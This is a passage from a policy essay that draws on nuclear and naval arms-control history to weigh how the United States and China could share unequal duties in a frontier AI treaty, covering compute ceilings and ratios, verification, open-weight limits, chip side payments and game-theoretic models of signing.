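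*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, instead criticises "a certain country" for leaving both the INF Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The ABM Treaty of 1972 gave the United States and the Soviet Union the same limits on missile defences. President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002, and Finke quotes his explanation that it hindered protection against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. Equal limits did not keep the United States in either treaty once it began to worry about third parties.

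### Two classes of state: the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. China met the deadline by just over two years. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they are not diverting nuclear material.

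A state cannot move from one class to the other by building a bomb. India, which first tested a nuclear device in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined.

In exchange for giving up nuclear weapons, the other states received two promises. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and calls on members to share it. Article VI commits every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but sets no number or deadline. Inspectors can therefore check whether the states without weapons have kept their commitment not to acquire them, but it is very hard to measure whether the states with weapons are making the effort that Article VI requires.

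West Germany and Japan worried from the start that inspections would put their civilian nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so in 1967 President Johnson offered to open most American civilian nuclear facilities to the same inspectors. Inspecting these facilities would do little to prevent proliferation, since the United States already had thousands of weapons, but it meant that American companies would share some of the burden.

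The NPT originally ran for 25 years. IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* notes that its members then had to decide whether it should continue. This gave the states without nuclear weapons some leverage. In 1995 they gave up future renewal votes by agreeing to extend the treaty indefinitely, in return for a stronger review process, a promise to complete a ban on nuclear tests and a resolution on the Middle East.

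The latest NPT review conference showed how little influence they have left. It ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The immediate obstacle was a dispute over Iran. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the American delegation insisted on text stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under international inspection.

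But the five nuclear-weapon states had already cooperated to weaken the section on their own duties. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) says they removed a call to begin disarmament negotiations, as well as milder requests for transparency. The final draft asked only for constructive dialogue. Global Issues' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, told them it was "simply wrong" to expect other states to keep their promises if the nuclear powers did not disarm.

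So far, almost all the states that promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons have kept their promise. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining the treaty in 1991. Of about 190 members, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Many states have instead expressed their anger by joining a 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons altogether. Finke counts 95 signatories, none of which has them.

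Most non-nuclear members have good reasons to stay that do not depend on Article VI. Each is safer if its neighbours have no bomb either, and a state that built one would lose that protection. Germany, Japan and South Korea also rely on American nuclear weapons for their defence. The states that most wanted a bomb either stayed outside the treaty or cheated.

These reasons would not persuade China to accept a permanent second-class position on frontier AI. It already has advanced developers, no ally offers it protection, and the state it worries about most would be in the privileged class. A two-class treaty would make more sense for countries that have no frontier developers and would benefit if their neighbours had none either.

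### China and the nuclear arsenals of the two largest powers

China has long argued for unequal duties in nuclear arms control. In its 2025 white paper, the State Council Information Office says that the countries with the largest arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities" to make drastic reductions, and that all the nuclear-weapon states should join multilateral talks only "when conditions are ripe".

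In 1982 China told the United Nations that it would take part in nuclear arms control after the two superpowers had stopped testing and producing nuclear weapons and had cut their arsenals by half. Both have since reduced their stockpiles by more than 80 percent, but China had dropped the 50 percent figure by then and has not replaced it. Without a number in the condition, China can put off its duty indefinitely. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* describes the current wording as a formula that Beijing has used to avoid serious arms control talks.

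China has around 620 warheads (Feng 2026, *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands*), while the United States has about 3,700 in its military stockpile and Russia has somewhat more. The US Defense Department expects China to pass 1,000 by the end of the decade. Washington cites that growth as a reason to include China in arms control, while Beijing cites the present gap as a reason to wait.

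*The United States, China, and the Future of Arms Control* (Zhao 2020) recounts that American officials insisted in 2020 that any extension of New START include China. China refused. Fu Cong, a senior Chinese arms control official, said that China would join the next day if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. President Biden extended the treaty in 2021 without China, and it expired in February 2026.

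President Putin had offered to keep observing New START's limits for another year while the United States and Russia negotiated. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump turned this down and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that includes China. At the NPT conference in April, the Chinese official Sun Xiaobo called the American proposal for multilateral talks an attempt to shift responsibility onto others. In October, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told the United Nations that asking China to join three-way talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and unworkable, according to Xinhua's *中国裁军大使：反对一些国家歪曲抹黑中国核政策* (2026).

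Equal limits would not solve the problem for three countries as they did for two. If each could deploy 1,550 warheads, the old New START limit, China could more than double its arsenal without breaking the treaty. American planners who fear a war with Russia and China together would have 1,550 warheads against a combined 3,100. If the treaty instead froze China's arsenal near 620 warheads, it would create another fixed ratio, with China held to the lower number as Japan was.

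Inspection adds to China's reluctance, because a smaller force depends more on secrecy. An attacker that knew where all of China's missiles were might hope to destroy most of them in a first strike, which would be much harder if China had several times as many. China's government maintains that transparency should be voluntary and that openness about intentions matters most. Its main example is its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and it has proposed a treaty in which all five recognised nuclear powers would make the same promise. Inspectors could not verify that a country intended to keep it. The duty would be formally equal, but the United States would have to change its policy and China would not.

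### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Their joint text, published as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, and only the last concerns nuclear weapons. In it, the leaders reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

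At their summit, the United States, China and Russia did not promise to reduce or limit their arsenals, or even to negotiate limits. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the dialogue has no timetable and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions. The three countries had gone further in January 2022, when they joined Britain and France in declaring a world without nuclear weapons their ultimate goal.

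China's position showed small signs of change. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement for the summit did not repeat the demand that the two larger powers make deep cuts first. That morning, Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had offered to stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000, and that this would be hard for him.

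If Trump's account is accurate, China has again stated its condition as a number. Cutting 2,000 warheads from the American stockpile of 3,700 would leave 1,700, still nearly three times China's present total. If China first built up to 1,000, the ratio would be about 5:3. But the only evidence for the offer is a remark in a television interview. Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026) reported that Li had repeated the demand for drastic American reductions a month earlier, and an omission from one speech is weak evidence of a new policy.

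China has also used talks as leverage. It held one round of arms control talks with the United States in November 2023 and suspended them the next year over American arms sales to Taiwan. Feng argues that Beijing uses the promise of dialogue, and the threat of ending it, to win concessions elsewhere. Washington may therefore have to make concessions for a promise of further dialogue before the two sides discuss any limits.

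### Which arrangements lasted

The length of time each treaty was in force gives only a rough measure of how well its design worked.

| Treaty | Final position of the parties | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Fixed ratio of 5:5:3 | 1923–1936 | Japan gave notice |
| SALT I interim agreement | Unequal freeze | 1972–1977 | It expired on schedule |
| INF Treaty | Zero for both | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew |
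| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Two permanent classes | 1970–present | Still in force |

Among rivals of comparable strength, permanent ratios worked least well. In 1935 Britain agreed to another, which allowed Germany a navy 35 percent the size of Britain's, and Hitler renounced it within four years. The unequal freeze in SALT I caused less trouble because it was temporary. Both sides kept to it after it expired, while they negotiated equal limits. The INF Treaty lasted 31 years, even though the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles under it as the United States did.

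The NPT is permanently unequal and has outlasted all of these treaties, so inequality alone does not make a treaty fail. But most of its non-nuclear members were never close to matching the nuclear powers, whereas Japan in 1922 had the world's third-largest navy and expected to grow.

This is a small sample, and the governments differed as much as the treaties. Militarists came to dominate Japan in the 1930s, while a reformer led the Soviet Union in 1987. Hitler would probably have broken a naval agreement with Britain even if it had allowed Germany an equal fleet. Still, the complaints in Tokyo and in the US Senate were about accepting a lower limit than the other side. When the Soviet Union made the larger cut, it ended up equal to the United States, an outcome that was easier to defend at home.

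A fixed ratio of computing power might appeal to Washington and Beijing at first, for the same reasons that the 5:3 naval ratio did. The United States would keep its lead, and China would avoid a race it might lose. But the ratio would become harder for Beijing to accept as China's chip industry grew, so giving it an expiry date would be safer. The arms control record favours a common ceiling that the leader reaches by giving up more.

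The INF Treaty is an imperfect model for such a ceiling. Hospitals and businesses also use computing power, so a limit of zero is unrealistic, and inspectors would have to measure how much there is rather than confirm that there is none. The Soviet Union could also destroy its missiles, whereas an American company that shut down its chips would still know how to train a better model.

The treaty would also have to deal with third countries, which helped end both the INF and ABM treaties. Finke recommends letting a party withdraw from an AI agreement in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. He chose that period because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and members would need time to stay ahead of an outsider that had started building one. The same clause would give the United States and China only four months' warning of each other's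 withdrawal. The Washington treaty required two years' notice, at a time when a battleship took about three years to build.

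## What different American and Chinese duties on frontier AI would consist of

America's lead over China is much larger in computing power than in the quality of its models. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) estimate that the United States has roughly ten times as much AI compute as China, with a likely range of 9 to 12 times, based on each country's stock of AI chips weighted by effectiveness. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, according to a Carnegie Endowment report on data centres.

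Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese models trail American frontier models by several months or more. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

A tenfold advantage in compute may produce so short a lead because extra compute brings diminishing returns and Chinese developers learn from American work. The economic model of an AI pause in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes both effects. In the model, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, so a tenfold increase would roughly triple it. Also in the model, a follower six months behind initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. That figure follows from the model's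 other assumptions, and nobody has measured it.

China's chip production is harder to estimate. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. Chip quality is easier to compare. Phillips-Robins and Tan report that Nvidia's H200, which Nvidia has already superseded, has about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than China's best chip, the Huawei 910C.

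The leading American developers tend to keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access to them, while many Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, publish theirs. Publishing weights suits a company that is short of chips, because users can run the models on their own hardware.

### Which limit would be equal?

Suppose the leader has a compute stock of 10 and the follower has 1, which is close to the present ratio. The table compares four rules that are worded the same for both.

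| Rule | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty (present stocks) | 10 | 1 | 10:1 | 9 |
| Neither may hold more than 1 | 1 | 1 | 1:1 | 0 |
| Each halves its stock | 5 | 0.5 | 10:1 | 4.5 |
| Each may add 5 | 15 | 6 | 2.5:1 | 9 |
| Neither may hold more than 10 | 10 | up to 10 | falls towards 1:1 | falls towards 0 |

Suppose the leader has a stock of 10 and the follower has a stock of 1. Under a ceiling of 1, the leader gives up 90 percent of its stock and the follower gives up nothing. If each side instead halves its stock, the leader still has ten times as much as the follower. A ceiling of 10 requires no cuts, but it immediately stops the leader from adding to its stock and lets the follower catch up.

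Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. At that rate, the follower's stock would reach 10 after about 20 months. China may not be able to make or buy chips that quickly, so a ceiling of 10 could bind only the United States for several years.

Governments may also disagree about whether the ratio or the gap between their stocks matters more. Under Gan's assumption about diminishing returns, halving both stocks would slow both countries' research by about 29 percent, and the leader's research would still be about three times as fast as the other country's. A military planner worried about how many AI systems the rival could run at once would care more about the gap, which halving reduces from 9 to 4.5.

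### The limits China already faces

The United States already limits China's compute without China's agreement. Until 2022, it generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies. The Biden administration then set out to keep as large a lead as possible. It blocked sales to China of chips above a fixed performance level, and later lowered that level.

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions. Since 15 January, the bureau, which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, has judged applications to sell such chips to China case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. The chips must fall below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. An exporter may send China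 at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States, and the sales must not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

Phillips-Robins and Tan calculate that these terms could still allow up to 2 million sales. In the example, if H200s made up 2 of the leader's 10 units, the follower could buy 1 unit. That would double its stock and cut the ratio to 5 to 1.

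In November 2026 the US government also tightened its rules on Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia and some other countries must now identify their end users. Sellers also need additional licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with pending sales have 90 days to get these licences (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies based in countries such as China to train advanced models on American chips.

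Renting is a problem for any treaty that counts compute by country. A Chinese company can train a model on chips it rents in Malaysia without adding to the stock of chips in China. Negotiators would have to decide whether compute counts towards the country where the chips are, the country of their owner or the country of their user.

Export controls do not require China's agreement or inspectors in Chinese data centres. They also reduce what China would give up by accepting a treaty limit, since it cannot freely buy the best chips anyway. But the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry, and the United States will lose that bargaining advantage if the industry succeeds.

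### A common limit on training runs

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would lead to human extinction. Their draft agreement would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in every country. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

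The limit of 16 chips makes large secret runs slow. If each H100 performs about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and about four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>.

The draft sets the same limit on training compute for all, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". American companies could keep using their existing models but could no longer use their larger stock of chips to train better ones. China would also give something up, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, four times the proposed limit.

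Other proposals set much higher compute thresholds. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests defining the most dangerous systems by a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, combined with evidence of unusual capabilities, as a common definition for both countries. A draft bill in Congress and a framework from a Chinese standards committee both single out advanced systems at around that level. A treaty that required safety tests above that threshold would interfere much less with American companies than MIRI's ceiling, and would leave their lead largely intact.

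Inspectors can estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips, how long they run and how busy they are. But the same number of FLOP produces a better model each year. If better algorithms and data made each unit of compute six times as productive every year, then after about two and a half years a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could produce a model that would take 10<sup>26</sup> today, and the 16 unmonitored chips would do the work of 1,600. At a threefold yearly improvement, reaching that point would take a little over four years.

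MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence, and lets the parties change the thresholds. The research ban would be much harder to verify than the limit on chips. The draft relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers, who would probably come forward more readily in the United States than in China. Changing the thresholds could also be difficult. The United States and China would initially be the only members of the council that governs the agreement, and if each had a veto, either could let the limit weaken by refusing to lower it.

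### A common limit on capability

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, proposed a different kind of ceiling in July 2026. In its imagined scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040. Before the pause, both countries raise a single limit on capability at the same time and rate, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

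A limit on capability does not weaken as algorithms improve, because it still covers a model that reaches the limit with less compute. But it depends on tests of what a model can do, and a government that wants its companies to advance has a reason to prefer lenient tests.

Breaking the limit also becomes easier as compute grows. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has just paused. If the pause has already lasted two years, the follower needs only 5.74 months, because it has more compute. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader needs 4.4 months even at the start of the pause. These figures are illustrative, since Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

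Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that under Plan A the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the agreement then collapsed, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, could run about 600 times faster than it would have without the agreement.

Plan A would let each country destroy the other's new compute. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working.

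These duties mirror each other, but carrying out the threat would affect the two countries very differently. By 2040 the United States would have 35 percent of the world's compute, China 20 percent and other countries 45 percent. The United States and China would also each keep their pre-agreement compute in storage, out of reach, and the American stock would be ten times China's. If both sides destroyed the rest, the American advantage would grow from less than 2:1 to 10:1. Punishing the other side's breach would therefore weaken China's relative position but strengthen that of the United States.

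### A fixed ratio of compute

A treaty could preserve an agreed ratio between the two countries' stocks instead of setting an equal ceiling. Phillips-Robins and Tan want the United States to manage its chip sales this way and aim for an advantage of about 8 or 9 to 1. The United States would sell China only a limited number of chips, all of which perform about as well as those China can already make in commercial quantities. In the example with stocks of 10 and 1, a target of 8 to 1 would let the follower buy another 0.25 units.

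Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, would prefer to stop exports whenever the American advantage fell below 10 to 1 and allow them again when it rose above that level.

Both proposals concern American exports, which Washington can control alone. A treaty ratio would also have to limit what Chinese factories produce. At 8 to 1, China could add one unit for every eight that the United States added. Both countries could keep adding units indefinitely, so a ratio would do little for a government whose main worry is how powerful AI becomes. It would also put China's inferior position in writing, as the Washington Naval Treaty did with Japan's.

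Officials would struggle to tell whether either side was keeping to the ratio. Moolenaar's trigger falls within the present estimate of 9 to 12, so they could not be sure whether his rule would allow sales today. They would need to know how many chips China has already installed, how many it makes, imports and smuggles, and how long each type lasts.

Moolenaar suggests that the intelligence agencies estimate the ratio once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that the agencies are not set up for this kind of commercial work, and that one mistaken estimate would affect a year's worth of orders. The effects would last longer than that, because chips stay useful for several years. DeepSeek, for example, probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that reached China before the United States tightened its controls in 2023.

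A ratio of American to Chinese chips stays meaningful as algorithms improve, as long as both countries have the better algorithms. But if only Chinese developers learned to get twice as much out of each chip, an American advantage of 10 to 1 in chips would amount to only 5 to 1, and the United States would want to renegotiate.

### Inspecting the leader more closely

The two countries could also accept the same ceiling but different inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes verification as a way to make one party more confident that another is following the agreed rules. Each side may need a different amount of inspection to gain that confidence.

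There is a good case for inspecting mainly the leading country while the other cannot yet train a model above the limit. If only American companies could do so, inspectors would learn little about compliance from visiting Chinese data centres. But inspections in China would have to start well before it came close to the limit, and a government that had gone years without them might resist the change.

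The leader's larger stock of chips is another reason to inspect it more closely. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. If each side hid the remaining 1.5 percent, a leader with 10 units of chips would have 0.15 units hidden and a follower with 1 unit would have 0.015. Inspectors would have to find 99.85 percent of the leader's chips to keep its hidden stock as small as the follower's.

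But heavier inspections would require the United States to show its rival the facilities that hold its most valuable models. MIRI's draft would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to chips, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among its risks. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a less intrusive arrangement. Governments would install special-purpose devices in data centres and build a shared data centre that both could verify. The shared centre would run checks on private information without revealing it. According to the study, this could make AI development in data centres verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. The study describes verification as less promising for AI in mobile devices, especially weapons, because governments would strongly resist inspections.

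The cost of verification looks manageable. According to the summary of a July interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, the initial hardware would cost several billion dollars, and verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre (Rodriguez and Cox 2026). The biggest American technology companies are spending some $670 billion on computing clusters in one year, so the addition would come to between $0.7 billion and $6.7 billion. Since America is building far more data centres than China, it would bear most of this cost unless the treaty divided it differently.

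Finding 98.5 percent of chips will become less reassuring as algorithms improve, because the missing chips will be able to do more. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. A major discovery that greatly reduced the compute needed for training could shorten that time considerably.

### Limits on publishing weights

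A treaty could forbid developers in both countries from publishing the weights of models above a certain level of capability. Compliance would be easy to check, since a published model is visible to everyone. The ban would burden China more because its developers rely more on publishing weights.

A later deadline for China, like the one in the Montreal Protocol, would work badly for frontier AI. Closing a factory ends its CFC production, but people can keep copying and running a model after it is published. Any dangerous model published before China's deadline would therefore remain available after it.

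Compensation makes more sense. If Chinese companies publish partly because they lack the chips to serve their users, access to more computing power would reduce what they lose by stopping. The United States might be reluctant to provide it, because chips that can run a model for customers can usually also help train one.

Governments can also control the distribution of models instead of their publication. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that the United States require cloud providers and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to check that foreign open models have passed American safety tests before hosting them. China could adopt similar rules or rely on the American system. The United States could start without China's agreement, but a model that failed the American tests might still be available on a Chinese site.

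Plan A would ban further advanced open-weight models. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that people would then have to run advanced models on government-monitored computers. A reply defending Plan A says the plan would still work without the ban. The ban might therefore be relaxed as a concession to China, although a published model could also help a secret project.

Better algorithms can make a limit on publication too weak. A model that seems harmless on release may become dangerous when people find better ways to use or train it, and nobody can recall the copies. Negotiators would therefore need to set the limit below the level that worries them today.

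### Chips in return for restraint

The most obvious side payment the United States could offer China is access to better chips. At the two countries' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The Carnegie article argues that Washington should reject "chips for safety", meaning looser controls in return for stronger Chinese commitments on AI safety.

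The two countries' duties under such a deal are hard to compare. Officials can count the chips shipped, but a promise to improve safety may be too vague to check. A specific duty, such as keeping training runs below an agreed size, would be easier to exchange for a set number of chips.

The United States also cannot take chips back if China stops complying. It could deliver them in instalments, but China would keep those already delivered. Renting out computing power would be safer, because an American company can cut off a customer's access to its data centre. The government could set the amount each year and reduce it after a breach. But the November rule restricts this kind of remote access, so Washington would have to make an exception for compliant Chinese companies.

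Rented compute is a weaker reward for China than chips it owns, because the United States could cut off access during an unrelated dispute. China might therefore want long contracts, or data centres in a third country that neither government controls.

Chips lose value as newer ones replace them, so the treaty would need to revise the reward as well as the duty. A fixed number of H200s would be worth much less to China in five years, while a promise of chips a fixed number of months behind the American frontier would bring China better hardware with each advance by Nvidia. For this reason, Phillips-Robins and Tan prefer to tie exports to the quality of China's own chips.

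### Sharing research and its benefits

A treaty could also give the follower access to what the leader builds. MIRI's draft mentions access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as a way to encourage countries to join. Plan A goes much further. It requires developers to publish how they train models, makes new models available around the world, and gives other countries a share of the wealth AI produces.

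Most of Plan A's terms, including a capability ceiling, mutual audits and open research, are the same for the United States and China. But open research would require more of the country that is ahead, because it has more discoveries to reveal. The United States also starts with ten times as much compute as China and would have less than twice as much by 2040. Both countries' stocks would grow enormously, so the United States would lose much of its lead without having to cut its compute.

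That result is intentional. Kokotajlo says the plan should let other companies and countries catch up with the frontier, to prevent a few companies or one government from controlling the most powerful AI. Forethought is broadly sympathetic to Plan A but worries that if the agreement broke down, China would be in a much stronger position to win the race that followed. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington would be least likely to accept the terms most attractive to Beijing.

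Inspectors would find it easier to confirm that developers had published their methods than that they had left nothing out. A company could describe its training accurately but omit the one technique that made it work. Audits of the computing clusters would help, because inspectors could compare the published account with the actual training run. But the United States cannot withdraw discoveries once they are public, just as it cannot recall chips it has sold.

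Plan A also leaves open how the two governments would settle disputes over what to allow. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns during use. Chinese regulators think this is safe, but American regulators do not. The American president and Xi Jinping argue, bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. The critic points out that governments usually sign agreements to avoid settling each dispute by a contest of power. The reply says that the plan would be an improvement even without a procedure for settling disputes, and invites better suggestions.

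The two countries' duties could also start at different times. Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that slowing the United States would slow China too, because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones.

One of Gan's interim proposals is to require AI companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and no more than 20 percent for research and development. He assumes that a company working at full speed puts half its compute into making models more capable. Given the diminishing returns in the model, cutting that share to 20 percent would slow the research by a little over a third at first. Because the limit is a share of each company's compute, regulators would not need to revise it each time companies bought more chips. But it would not limit total progress, because the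 compute available for research would grow as companies added chips. Regulators would also have to distinguish research from serving customers when both run on the same chips.

If the United States moved first, it would need to know how long it could wait for China to respond. By Gan's figure, if it had a six-month lead and halted completely, it would have at most about 12 months before China caught up. A shorter deadline for China's answer would be safer, because the American lead would shrink while the two governments negotiated.

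## Whether both governments would gain by signing

Without a treaty on frontier AI, the United States and China would probably keep racing. To meet the participation condition, a treaty would have to offer each government more than it expects to gain from that race. That expectation depends on how each government estimates its chance of winning, the value of winning, and the risk that an uncontrolled system ruins both countries.

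Researchers have built several models of the choice whether to sign. They had to assume most of the numbers, so the models cannot predict what either government will do. The models are more useful for working out which beliefs would make a treaty worth signing, and which side would have to offer the other something extra.

### A leader that expects to win

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study agreements that governments would enforce through a second processor on each AI chip. This processor could report how the owner uses the chip or block forbidden uses. In an appendix, they ask when two rival powers would join such an agreement and keep to it.

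In the model, each state gets a payoff of 1 if both comply. If the agreement fails, the two states race. The loser gets 0, and a catastrophe leaves both with 0. A state's expected payoff from racing is the value of winning, times the chance of avoiding catastrophe, times its own chance of winning. It prefers the agreement if this payoff is below 1.

In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. Racing is then worthwhile only for a state with more than a 74 percent chance of winning, because 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.74 is about 1.

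With the values in Aarne and Petrie's example, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would get 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, slightly more than the agreement offers. They write that even such a leader might gain by joining, given plausible values, and in this example it would if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent. The table shows how the answer changes with the value of winning.

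| Value of winning (agreement = 1) | Leader's payoff from racing, at 10 percent risk | Risk above which the leader joins |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.86 | Joins at any risk |
| 1.5 | 1.08 | 17 percent |
| 2 | 1.44 | 38 percent |
| 5 | 3.60 | 75 percent |

The higher values are plausible. Aarne and Petrie estimate that a state would value winning at between 2 and 10 if it valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount, and at near 1 if it were content with its present position. They chose 1.5 as a reasonable balance, but nobody has measured the true figure for either government.

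They also treat losing the race as equal to a catastrophe, although a government would presumably rather lose to its rival than see humanity destroyed. They acknowledge that equating the two makes racing look somewhat worse than it is.

If the leader is only just unwilling to sign, the follower can offer concessions. In the main example, China would have to make the agreement worth 0.08 more to the United States. China could give up that much and still do better than by racing, which would give it only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. The unequal terms would then favour the United States, and China might accept more inspections, for instance, or a lower limit on its compute. This is the reverse of the Montreal Protocol, where the richer countries paid. But if winning were worth 5, the United States would want another 2.6, which is more than everything China gets from the agreement, so no concession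 would be large enough.

To keep the United States in the treaty, China would need to offer a benefit that continued for as long as the United States complied. If China made only a single concession at signing, the United States would face the same two payoffs a year later and would again do slightly better by racing.

### A follower that would race alone

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that self-interest could lead both countries to pause work on superintelligence. Their model also has a middle case in which only the leading country pauses. Some of these researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban.

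Each state chooses to race or to pause. Racing is faster, but a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the AI it has built. A state that pauses puts safety first and avoids that risk. In the harshest version of the model, a state gets 1 if it wins and keeps control of its AI, and 0 if its rival does. If the winner loses control, both states suffer the same harm, and the result depends mainly on how large they think that harm would be.

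Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. The formulas in the paper's appendix then give these outcomes.

| Cost of losing control (safe win = 1) | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.35 | Races | Races |
| 1.35 to 3.56 | Pauses | Races |
| Above 3.56 | Pauses | Pauses |

At a cost of 2, which falls in the middle row, pausing alone lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88 to 62 percent. The leader's expected payoff is still 0.51, compared with 0.45 if it races too, because its own system no longer adds to the danger. If the leader pauses, the follower gets 0.21 by racing and 0.12 by pausing, so it races.

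A side payment could solve this. If the follower also paused, the leader's payoff would rise from 0.51 to 0.88, while the follower's would fall by 0.09. Both would gain if the leader paid the follower between 0.09 and 0.37 to pause. Here the United States would pay China, whereas in Aarne and Petrie's example China had to make the concession.

The two models give different results because restraint has a different meaning in each. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses can still win. When both pause, the leader builds superintelligence first 88 percent of the time, but more carefully, so it loses very little from a mutual pause. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a state that joins the agreement gives up the chance of victory.

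A treaty that required safety tests but preserved the American lead would be closer to the first case, and Washington would have good reason to offer China something to join. If the treaty instead prevented anyone from winning, it would be closer to the second case, and Washington might want something from Beijing in return for signing.

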